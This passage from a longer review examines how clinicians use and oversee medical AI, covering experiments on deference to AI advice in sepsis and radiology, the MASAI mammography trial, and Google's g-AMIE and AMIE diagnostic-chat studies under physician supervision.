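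Being observed may have made the doctors more careful, since they wore a camera on their faces and carried a laptop in a backpack while a researcher stood beside the bed. But the radiologists also knew they were in a study, so observation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The researchers' final question about each patient, whether the doctor would stop the AI, may have mattered more because it reminded the doctor that stopping it might be necessary. A system that really acted by itself might give no such reminder, and the doctor would have to notice the problem during other work. The simulation also had no time pressure, which *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, lists among the conditions that can make clinicians accept wrong suggestions.

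### The same treatments with ordinary errors

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) later tested similar decisions without planting extreme doses. In this online experiment, 228 American critical care physicians received up to six difficult written cases, with recommendations from a real AI. They chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, which five sepsis experts had already scored. The physicians did not record a decision before seeing the advice.

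Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it 26.8% of the time, while physicians without AI chose the same treatment 8.0% of the time. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, so specialist knowledge didn't reliably help them tell which recommendations to adopt when the errors were less obvious. These physicians also had no earlier decision to compare with the advice and nobody with them, so the experiment cannot show that the size of the errors alone explains this result.

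Physicians who saw the AI's advice still chose one of the best treatments in 56.3% of decisions, whereas following the AI every time would have done so in only 31.8%. Physicians without AI did so in 47.1%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be among the best than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a surprising recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. One physician reported spending more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

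Moving partway towards poor advice works only if the advice is nearly right. In these six cases, a good treatment was often close to the AI's poor one. In the Imperial simulation, the unsafe doses were so extreme that even a partial move towards them could have been harmful.

Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians' own reasoning. They randomly assigned some physicians to see two or three options to consider, and others to see only options to avoid. Physicians shown options to consider chose one of the best treatments in 47.9% of decisions. Those shown options to avoid did so in 42.9%, which was significantly lower than the 56.3% for a single recommendation. Some physicians found conflicting options frustrating. Leaving more of the decision to physicians also did not make the AI's mistakes easier to resist. When the AI wrongly warned against a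 good treatment, physicians chose it less often (4.1%, compared with 15.5% without AI).

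## Combining radiologists' judgments with AI, or dividing the cases between them

A hospital with an accurate AI could let it decide some cases, leave others to physicians working alone, and combine the two only where the combination does better than either. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a large experiment with radiologists to work out how to divide cases among these three options. The figures below come from the paper's November 2025 revision unless otherwise stated.

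### The same X-rays with and without AI

Most of the 227 radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for American hospitals, so reading X-rays through an online interface was close to their normal job. The experiment used chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results.

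The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image to estimate the probability of each of several abnormalities. The main analysis covers two of them: airspace opacity (a pale area where something such as fluid or pus fills part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. For each abnormality, the radiologists gave their own probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Beforehand, they read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions.

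Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%.

Radiologists vary so much in skill that comparing separate groups would have required far more of them. The researchers therefore compared radiologists with themselves, using three designs:

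- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, read 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it.

The researchers paid the teleradiology companies per case. They also offered some radiologists, chosen at random, a chance to win a $120 bonus, and the chance was higher the closer their answers came to the specialists' verdict. The bonus did not significantly affect accuracy, and the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the films, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the results.

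### An accurate AI that did not help on average

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means the probability that a randomly chosen film with an abnormality gets a higher rating than one without it, and the AI scored 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with radiologists' unassisted answers scored 0.88, so the radiologists' answers contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

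The table shows how each kind of information changed the radiologists' answers. The error is the difference between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict. For example, a radiologist who gives a 30% probability to an abnormality that the specialists consider absent has an error of 30 percentage points.

| | X-ray only | Change with AI | Change with clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
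| Distance from the AI's prediction | 21.2 points | −4.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Error | 22.6 points | +0.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Time per patient | 154 seconds | +6 seconds | +8 seconds |

The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions but became no more accurate, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history reduced their error by a small but statistically significant amount. The specialists who set the standard had also seen the history, which may have brought their judgments closer to those of radiologists who had it.

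The average combines gains in accuracy on some cases with losses on others. Seeing the AI's probability made radiologists more accurate when it was near zero, but less accurate when it was in the uncertain middle of the range. The AI also improved accuracy when radiologists had been unsure without it and reduced accuracy when they had been confident that an abnormality was absent. This second pattern is weaker evidence of an effect of the AI, because a radiologist who gives an extreme answer once will often give a milder one on rereading the film, with or without AI.

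The main conclusions have not changed since Agarwal and colleagues released an earlier version in June 2023, with 180 radiologists. In that version, the AI outperformed almost two-thirds of participants, compared with 78% in the newer one. The researchers also cited the extra time that radiologists took with AI as a reason for the two to work separately, but in the newer version they treat the time as practically the same with or without AI.

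How the AI's accuracy compares with the radiologists' depends heavily on who defines the right answer. When the researchers replaced the Mount Sinai specialists' verdict with the average answer of the other participants who had seen the clinical history, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of the radiologists. But the AI still did not improve average accuracy, so the main result does not depend on the choice of specialists.

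### How a radiologist should combine two opinions

Someone who combines information correctly will not, on average, do worse with more of it. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

The rule is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives this prediction to patients with the abnormality than to patients without it. The ideal reader multiplies her own odds by that ratio. The researchers' model allows for two errors of weighting:

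log(final odds) = *b* · log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* · log(own odds)

The weight *b* applies to the AI's evidence and *d* to the radiologist's own reading, and both equal 1 for an ideal reader. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to her own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They use "automation bias" only for the opposite case, where *b* is larger than *d*, although the term usually has a broader meaning.

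In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87. The estimates come from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has an abnormality, and the AI's prediction is six times as common in patients who have it as in patients who don't. For now, assume that the AI's evidence is entirely new to her.

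1. The correct final odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.
2. With the estimated weights, the AI's evidence shrinks from 6 to 6^0.26, or about 1.6, and her own odds become 0.25^0.87, or about 0.30. The final odds are about 0.48, which is a probability of 32%.

The difference could change whether the patient gets follow-up. The radiologists' recommendations suggest that they typically considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed abnormality. Someone with that view should recommend follow-up when the probability of an abnormality is above one in three. This patient would get it at 60% but narrowly miss it at 32%.

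Even so, this radiologist's decision is no worse than it would have been without AI, since at 20% she would not have recommended follow-up either. The researchers prove that AI never harms the decisions of a radiologist who weights her own reading correctly but gives the AI too little weight, because her estimate still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Underweighting therefore cannot explain why uncertain predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

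### Counting the same shadow twice

The harm comes from a second mistake, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect. Radiologists treat the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own opinion. But a radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so much of what the AI has detected is already part of her opinion, and she should adjust it only for what the prediction adds.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of an abnormality at 25%. The AI's prediction of 30% is based only on the same shadow, so it gives her no new information and she should stay at 25%. But because about 15% of patients have the abnormality, a prediction of 30%, taken by itself, looks like evidence of an abnormality, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If she treats it as independent of her own estimate and gives it full weight, her estimate rises to 45%. Even with a weight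 of only 0.26, it rises to about 30%.

She can also change her estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives films with a shadow like this a much higher score, then a score of 30% should lower her estimate slightly. She raises it instead, because 30% is still above the overall average. On average, seeing an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates, whereas the ideal reader would have lowered theirs.

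The researchers estimated what the AI added to each reading by training a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's unassisted answers and the AI's predictions. They then sorted the readings by what would happen if the radiologist ignored the overlap between those answers and predictions.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
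|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| Moves the right way, but may go too far | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Moves the wrong way | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

Weighted by their shares, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly, which is why the AI appeared to have no effect on average.

The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they undervalued the AI relative to themselves. Radiologists' probability estimates can be inaccurate, and in this experiment they averaged 23% for abnormalities that were present about 15% of the time. When the researchers corrected the unassisted estimates for such errors, the version of the model in which radiologists ignored the overlap still fitted best, but the weights became nearly equal, at 0.59 for the AI and 0.62 for the radiologist's own reading.

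The formula also implies, oddly, that a radiologist whose own estimate is 50% should become more worried after seeing an AI prediction of 30%. Someone who averaged the two numbers would become less worried. Agarwal and colleagues tried a more flexible formula and found nearly the same boundary between recommending follow-up and not recommending it. The model may describe radiologists' decisions well overall without describing how they think.

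A low average weight on AI is compatible with the mammography experiments, in which radiologists often followed wrong advice. A radiologist can underuse good predictions and still be misled by bad ones, particularly if she mistakes the AI's prediction for independent confirmation of her own judgment. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests either training people to combine AI predictions with their own judgment better or training the AI to focus on information they are not already using. The second approach might make the AI less accurate on its own but more useful to a radiologist.

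### Choosing who decides each case

If radiologists combine information badly, the hospital can reduce the damage by choosing when to combine it. The AI's prediction is available before anyone opens the film, so Agarwal and colleagues use it to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. For each value of the prediction, they choose the option with the lowest total cost:

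total cost = *m* × expected harm from errors + cost of the radiologist's time

Here *m* is the cost of a missed diagnosis in dollars. The expected harm counts a missed diagnosis as one and a false alarm as a fraction of one, which the researchers set using the radiologists' own recommendations. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient, with or without AI, and that the AI costs nothing.

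In a hypothetical example, a missed diagnosis costs $1,000, and the harm from errors is as follows:

| | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident the film is clear: harm per 100 films | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total cost per film | **$20** | $60 | $40 |
| AI unsure: harm per 100 films | 25 | 17 | 20 |
| Total cost per film | $250 | **$180** | $210 |

The AI should decide the first kind of film, and a radiologist should decide the second without seeing the AI's prediction. Seeing the prediction improves her decisions on the first kind, but they are still worse than the AI's alone. If a missed diagnosis cost only $50, the AI should decide both kinds, because the reduction in errors from using a radiologist would no longer be worth $10.

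The experiment's results follow the same pattern. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should be involved in more cases, up to about half, and should work without AI in most of them. Compared with having radiologists read every film alone, the most accurate division results in fewer harmful errors and saves $5 of radiologist time per patient.

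The recommendation to divide cases between radiologists and AI, rather than combine their judgments, follows from the radiologists' mistakes. If radiologists didn't make these mistakes, the best policy would show them the AI's prediction in many more cases. Even then, if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would have made the same decision.

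### What the division assumes

The calculation covers one abnormality at a time. A chest X-ray can show dozens, and if a radiologist has to open the film anyway to look for a broken rib, letting the AI decide about airspace opacity saves her little time. The $10 saving is realistic only if the AI can read the whole film without her or if the referring doctor has asked about only one abnormality.

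It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining films as they did in the experiment. But a radiologist who knows that the AI has removed the easy films may expect more disease in the rest and change her judgements accordingly. The researchers leave this problem to later work.

Their results for very high AI predictions are also imprecise, because few patients had them. The case for automation is therefore much stronger for films the AI rates as clear than for those it rates as abnormal. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better AI would change which cases go to the AI and which go to the radiologist.

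Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's four authors, has since argued for such a division in practice. In a July 2025 editorial, he and the cardiologist Eric Topol called for clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

### Testing a division before using it

Two of the other authors later studied how people respond once the AI has sorted the cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true or false, with the help of an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The results described here come from an August 2026 version of the paper.

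Their method requires only one curve, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person answers correctly after learning that the AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should automate wherever that number is higher than *V*(*x*). For example, if the AI is 95% sure and people who see this are right 90% of the time, involving them adds five errors per 100 statements. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown, and not on how the AI selects the cases or words its message.

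The researchers estimated the curve in a first experiment and used it to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, which they then tested in a second. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. In the best arrangement, the AI judged the statements on which it was confident, and people judged the rest after seeing the AI's probability. Withholding that probability made no significant difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work, as in the radiology paper.

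When a human had to make every decision, however, people did significantly better with the AI's probability than without it. This matters for hospitals that cannot legally let an AI decide alone. A signal with three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability.

These participants also underused the AI, but for a different reason than the researchers had given for radiologists. They gave the AI's predictions roughly the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. Telling such people that the AI is accurate might help little, since they already believe it.

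The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would send far fewer statements to people and be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Fact-checking by lay people differs greatly from radiology, though, and radiologists may keep an advantage for longer when they have a clinical history that the AI lacks.

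### A Swedish trial in which AI assigned the readers

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, tested a more cautious division of labour on real patients. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

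The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be aggressive and include cancers that the radiologists overlooked. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, covering two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

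| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did so. The trial therefore shows that replacing most second readings with AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by much, but not that it lowered the rate.

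Sensitivity, which here counts interval cancers as missed, rose significantly without more false alarms. However, the detection rates imply that screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, while that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have harmed the woman. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. Following the same women through later screening rounds would help to settle the question, because those rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward.

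The 44% reduction in screen reading came almost entirely from the AI assigning most examinations to one radiologist instead of two. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations in the AI group had a single reader. Every 100 women therefore needed about 110 readings (90 for those with one reader and 20 for the ten with two) instead of 200, a 45% reduction even if each reading takes as long as before.

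### Why MASAI does not measure deference

The trial randomly assigned women to a whole screening system, and its results describe how well that system worked. The researchers did not plant errors or ask radiologists for an unassisted opinion first, so the results do not distinguish cancers that radiologists caught because of the AI's mark from those they had seen themselves.

Deference could still have affected the results. When the AI gave a woman with cancer a low score, only one radiologist read her mammogram, and the score might also have reassured that radiologist, as low scores may have done in Taib and colleagues' experiment. The number of interval cancers in MASAI reflects any such harm as well as the benefit of cancers that radiologists found because of the AI, so the benefit may have outweighed harm that still occurred. The trial's radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced,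 according to the Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, and a less experienced single reader might miss more.

MASAI also did not test the division that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman on its own, and the radiologists had the AI's help on the cases they read. The trial supports using AI to decide where a second radiologist is most useful. A trial of whether radiologists should also see the AI's scores and marks would need a third group, in which the AI assigned the readers but they could not see its output.

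## AI that interviews the patient while a physician approves the plan

Agarwal and colleagues divided cases between AI and radiologists. Google's g-AMIE instead divides each consultation. The AI interviews the patient, and a physician later decides what to tell the patient. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system for medical conversations. The "g" stands for guardrails, which are meant to stop the AI from giving individual medical advice during the interview.

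### How g-AMIE works

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe three programs built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. One talks to the patient, one checks its replies and one writes the notes. A consultation has five steps:

1. In a text chat, the AI asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family history and habits until it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses.
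2. It asks narrower questions to decide between those diagnoses. It then summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections and questions.
3. Throughout the chat, the checking program screens each reply before the patient sees it. If a reply suggests a diagnosis, test or treatment for that patient, the program rewrites it, making up to three attempts.
4. After the chat, the third program writes a note containing the patient's account, any measurements, a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
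5. A primary care physician reads the transcript, note and draft message on one screen and edits them. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The guardrails apply only to the chat. The draft message contains a diagnosis and a plan, but the patient receives it only after a physician approves it and takes responsibility for it. Vedadi and colleagues classify this arrangement as Level I autonomy in the American billing codes.

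Checking g-AMIE's work is like checking an AI-drafted radiology report, except that the physician has less to check it against. A radiologist who doubts a draft can look at the image, but a physician overseeing g-AMIE has only the patient's answers to the AI's questions. If the AI never asked about black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, the physician may not learn from the transcript that the patient has them.

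### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can diagnose and treat patients, often with some supervision by a physician. The comparison group had 20 physicians with a median of 4.5 years' experience, 10 nurse practitioners with a median of 8 years, and 10 physician assistants with a median of 6.

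These clinicians, following the same rules as the AI, interviewed the patient by text without giving individual advice, then wrote a note and a draft message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, oversaw the work. The researchers did not tell them who had conducted each interview. Nineteen independent physicians then rated the results.

| Share of the 60 cases | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
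|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Raters judged the overseer's decision appropriate | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |
| Raters judged overall quality favourably after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Raters judged overall quality poor or very poor after review | 20.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |

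An automatic rater scored the top diagnoses using the same language model as g-AMIE, so it could have favoured the AI's wording. However, the independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's lists of diagnoses more highly than the clinicians'.

### Why the clinicians were at a disadvantage

Google designed the procedure for an AI, and the clinicians had no training in it. Physicians normally learn to form a diagnosis while they ask questions, and they can tell the patient what they think, but here they had to keep their opinions from the patient. One physician broke the rules by telling a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine that blood tests were on the way, which would be normal in an ordinary consultation. The clinicians also had to type everything, whereas the AI could produce long replies and notes with almost no effort.

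The physicians did worse than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants on many measures. This may be because the physicians had less experience, or because their training links questions to diagnosis more closely than nursing education does. Stutz and Harris (2025), two of the Google researchers, warn in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the experiment probably underestimates clinicians considerably. The experiment shows that g-AMIE suits this procedure better than clinicians who weren't trained in it, but not that g-AMIE interviews patients better than a doctor who can talk to them and examine them.

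### Where the time saving comes from

Overseers spent about 40% less time on a g-AMIE case than physicians had spent on a complete text consultation in an earlier experiment, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). No group in the new experiment held complete consultations, so the comparison is across studies, and differences in the cases or the physicians could account for some of the gap.

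The baseline is also slow, because typing takes longer than talking. If a typed consultation takes 20 minutes and a spoken one takes 10, a 12-minute review of the AI's work would save 8 minutes compared with typing but add 2 compared with talking. Physicians would also have to hold any follow-up consultations that overseers requested, as happened in 4 of the 60 g-AMIE cases.

In the new experiment, overseers took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. The overseer saves time because someone else, either an AI or a nurse, has done the interview. If an AI does it, no clinician has to spend time on the interview.

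### How many serious errors the overseers corrected

The raters' quality scale gives a rough answer. A "fair" case contained at least one clinically significant error, but the overseer corrected it and made the right decision. In a "poor" case, the overseer left such an error uncorrected, made the wrong decision, or both. "Very poor" meant serious errors at every stage, while "good" and "excellent" cases had none. If the favourable ratings in the table above were "good" or "excellent", the percentages correspond to these numbers of cases:

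| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious error | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| Serious error, which the overseer corrected | 7 | 18 | 19 |
| Serious error remained, or the overseer decided wrongly | 12 | 21 | 15 |

The overseers corrected 7 of the 19 g-AMIE cases that had a serious error (37%), compared with 37 of 73 (51%) when a clinician did the interview. The difference could easily be due to chance. The g-AMIE cases ended better mainly because fewer of them had serious errors at the start, not because the overseers caught more.

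These counts are approximate because the raters seem to have applied the scale loosely. A "good" case required a correct decision by the overseer, but raters judged 41 g-AMIE cases favourably while finding the overseer's decision appropriate in only 30. The scale also does not distinguish errors the overseer missed from errors the overseer introduced.

Overseers' edits improved the list of diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 g-AMIE cases and made it worse in 13, though a worse list is not necessarily dangerous. Edits improved the clinicians' lists more often, in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of the other clinicians'. The Aachen readers likewise made good AI output worse when they changed correct template entries. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the decline in g-AMIE's lists could be partly regression towards the mean, since a list that is already very good has more room to get worse than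 to improve.

Overseers were better at correcting invented or misremembered facts. The rate of these errors was 12.5% for g-AMIE, 21% for the physicians and 14.3% for the other clinicians. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. In the examples the researchers examined, overseers consistently corrected such mistakes, perhaps because they could compare the note with the transcript.

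Omissions are harder to notice than written errors. In every group, raters found several cases in which the plan should have included a move from text to a video or in-person consultation but didn't. Overseers often added this kind of step, so they caught some of these omissions. They were less likely to notice that the interviewer had failed to ask a question. g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs on the researchers' checklists, more than either group of clinicians, although the researchers would not expect even a good doctor to ask about all of them.

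The experiment cannot show how much the overseers deferred to the AI, because the researchers did not plant errors and no group of overseers worked from the transcript alone, without a proposed diagnosis.

### What the overseers liked

Overseers rated the experience of reviewing a case as fair or better for 80% of g-AMIE's cases, 65% of the physicians' and 75% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. The difference between g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants was not statistically significant. The patient actors also preferred g-AMIE, which they found more empathetic and better at listening.

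These preferences affect whether people would use the system, but they are weak evidence that it is safe, as are the Madrid doctors' high ratings of their assistant. The actors, in particular, had no illness that could get worse. The overseers' approval is not much stronger evidence. Overseers sent 93% of the messages that followed g-AMIE's interviews, but raters judged 20% of its cases poor or very poor after review. Overseers also sent 93% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' messages, even though raters rated the quality of those cases much lower.

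### One hundred real patients with a physician watching

A later version of AMIE interviewed real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients completed a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The Lancet has since published the study, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), but the figures here come from the March 2026 preprint unless otherwise stated. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded both this study and the g-AMIE experiment.

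Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, with a disclaimer to discuss these with their doctor. The doctor could read the transcript and a summary before the appointment. AMIE also produced a treatment plan, but the researchers kept it for their own analysis.

One of seven internal medicine physicians supervised each chat. The patient shared their screen on a video call, and the supervisor watched with their own camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

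- someone was at immediate risk of harm
- the AI was causing the patient serious distress
- the conversation could lead to clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. A different doctor then saw the patient at the appointment.

The supervisors never stopped a chat for safety reasons, but they made remarks to three patients, either during the chat or at the end. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which appeared after the Lancet publication, says supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

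### What no stops in 100 chats can establish

The result is good evidence that obvious dangers were uncommon among these patients, but it cannot show that they were very rare. If a share *p* of chats would need stopping, the probability of seeing none in 100 is

(1 − *p*)^100.

If 1% of chats needed stopping, a study of this size would still have a 37% chance of seeing no stops. At 3%, the chance falls to about 5%, so the study can rule out rates above roughly 3% with 95% confidence. If AMIE had interviewed the patients for all 1,452 urgent care visits scheduled at the clinic during the study, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 chats that needed stopping. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats in a row without a stop.

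Even the 3% limit applies only to patients like those in the study. The researchers excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care, so the study provides little evidence on whether AMIE can recognise an emergency and send the patient to hospital. They also removed two patients whose chats revealed a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, although the clinic's records gave a different reason for their visit. A clinic that used the system routinely would encounter such patients too. The participants also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed how they used the chatbot.

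Stops are also a narrow measure of error. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses omitted the patient's final diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases with follow-up, and its first choice was wrong in 43. None of these errors led to a stop, and most gave the supervisor no reason for one, because nobody yet knew the final diagnosis. Supervisors could also wait until the conversation after the chat to make a correction. The three remarks, or six by the later count, therefore better indicate how often a physician had something to add, but they exclude anything the supervisor missed.

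The study did not compare AMIE with usual care, so it cannot show how much the system improves on an ordinary appointment. Two of the researchers acknowledge this limitation in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026). Google announced a national randomised trial with the healthcare provider Included Health in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026). The trial will compare the AI with standard practice in online consultations. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as under way.

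### Watching live or reviewing later

Live supervision takes far more physician time than delayed review. In the Boston study, one physician had to be present for the whole chat and the conversation afterwards, and another still saw the patient. Supervisors also had to help some patients set up screen sharing, and older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly or had complicated histories. This much supervision makes sense in a first safety study but would be hard to justify as a way of saving labour. Delayed review takes less time per patient than a typed consultation, and physicians can do it whenever they are free.

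That flexibility is useful only if physicians find time to review the cases. In Boston, doctors had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before 16 of the 60 appointments for which they returned a survey. Those patients still saw a doctor, but under g-AMIE's rules, a patient waits for an answer until a physician has time to review the case.

One of the simulated cases shows why waiting can be dangerous. A 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain didn't mention that she had vomited something that looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of stomach bleeding, until g-AMIE asked whether it had missed anything. g-AMIE replied that this could be significant but, as its rules required, did not tell her what to do. It ended the chat by saying she would get instructions by email. The overseer later approved an urgent camera examination of her stomach and added a warning to go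 to hospital if the vomiting returned. The warning was valuable, but a real patient might have started bleeding again before the email arrived.

A live supervisor could have given the warning immediately, as two of the Boston supervisors did when they checked for an emergency or explained when to seek emergency care. Delayed review can stop a bad plan from reaching the patient, but it cannot undo a harmful remark in the chat or shorten the wait for urgent help. The ban on individual advice reduces the risk of harmful remarks but may increase the risk of delay. Overseers in the g-AMIE experiment wanted more ways to respond, such as phoning the patient or calling an ambulance.

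Physicians who supervise live may become less attentive after watching many uneventful chats, though the Boston study did not test this. A physician who reviews the chat later can reread a confusing answer and take time to think about it.

Some services use an arrangement between the two. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the French company Alan, which excludes high-risk conversations. A general practitioner has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over. Mistakes can be corrected sooner this way, but a doctor has to be available throughout. Physicians could instead review most chats later, with the AI alerting one immediately when a patient mentions a warning sign. That could have helped the woman with stomach pain, because g-AMIE recognised that the coffee grounds mattered. It would not help if the AI failed to ask about a warning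 sign or recognise it.

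## Do explanations and warnings help clinicians catch AI errors?

Along with an AI's answer, software can show the reviewing physician the AI's reasons, a warning that the AI makes mistakes, or an indication of how likely that answer is to be right. Reasons help physicians catch errors only if they are less convincing when the answer is wrong. If they are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, physicians will follow the AI more often in both cases.

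### Three ways of presenting a diagnosis

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats of explanation. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, 20 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each puzzle had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

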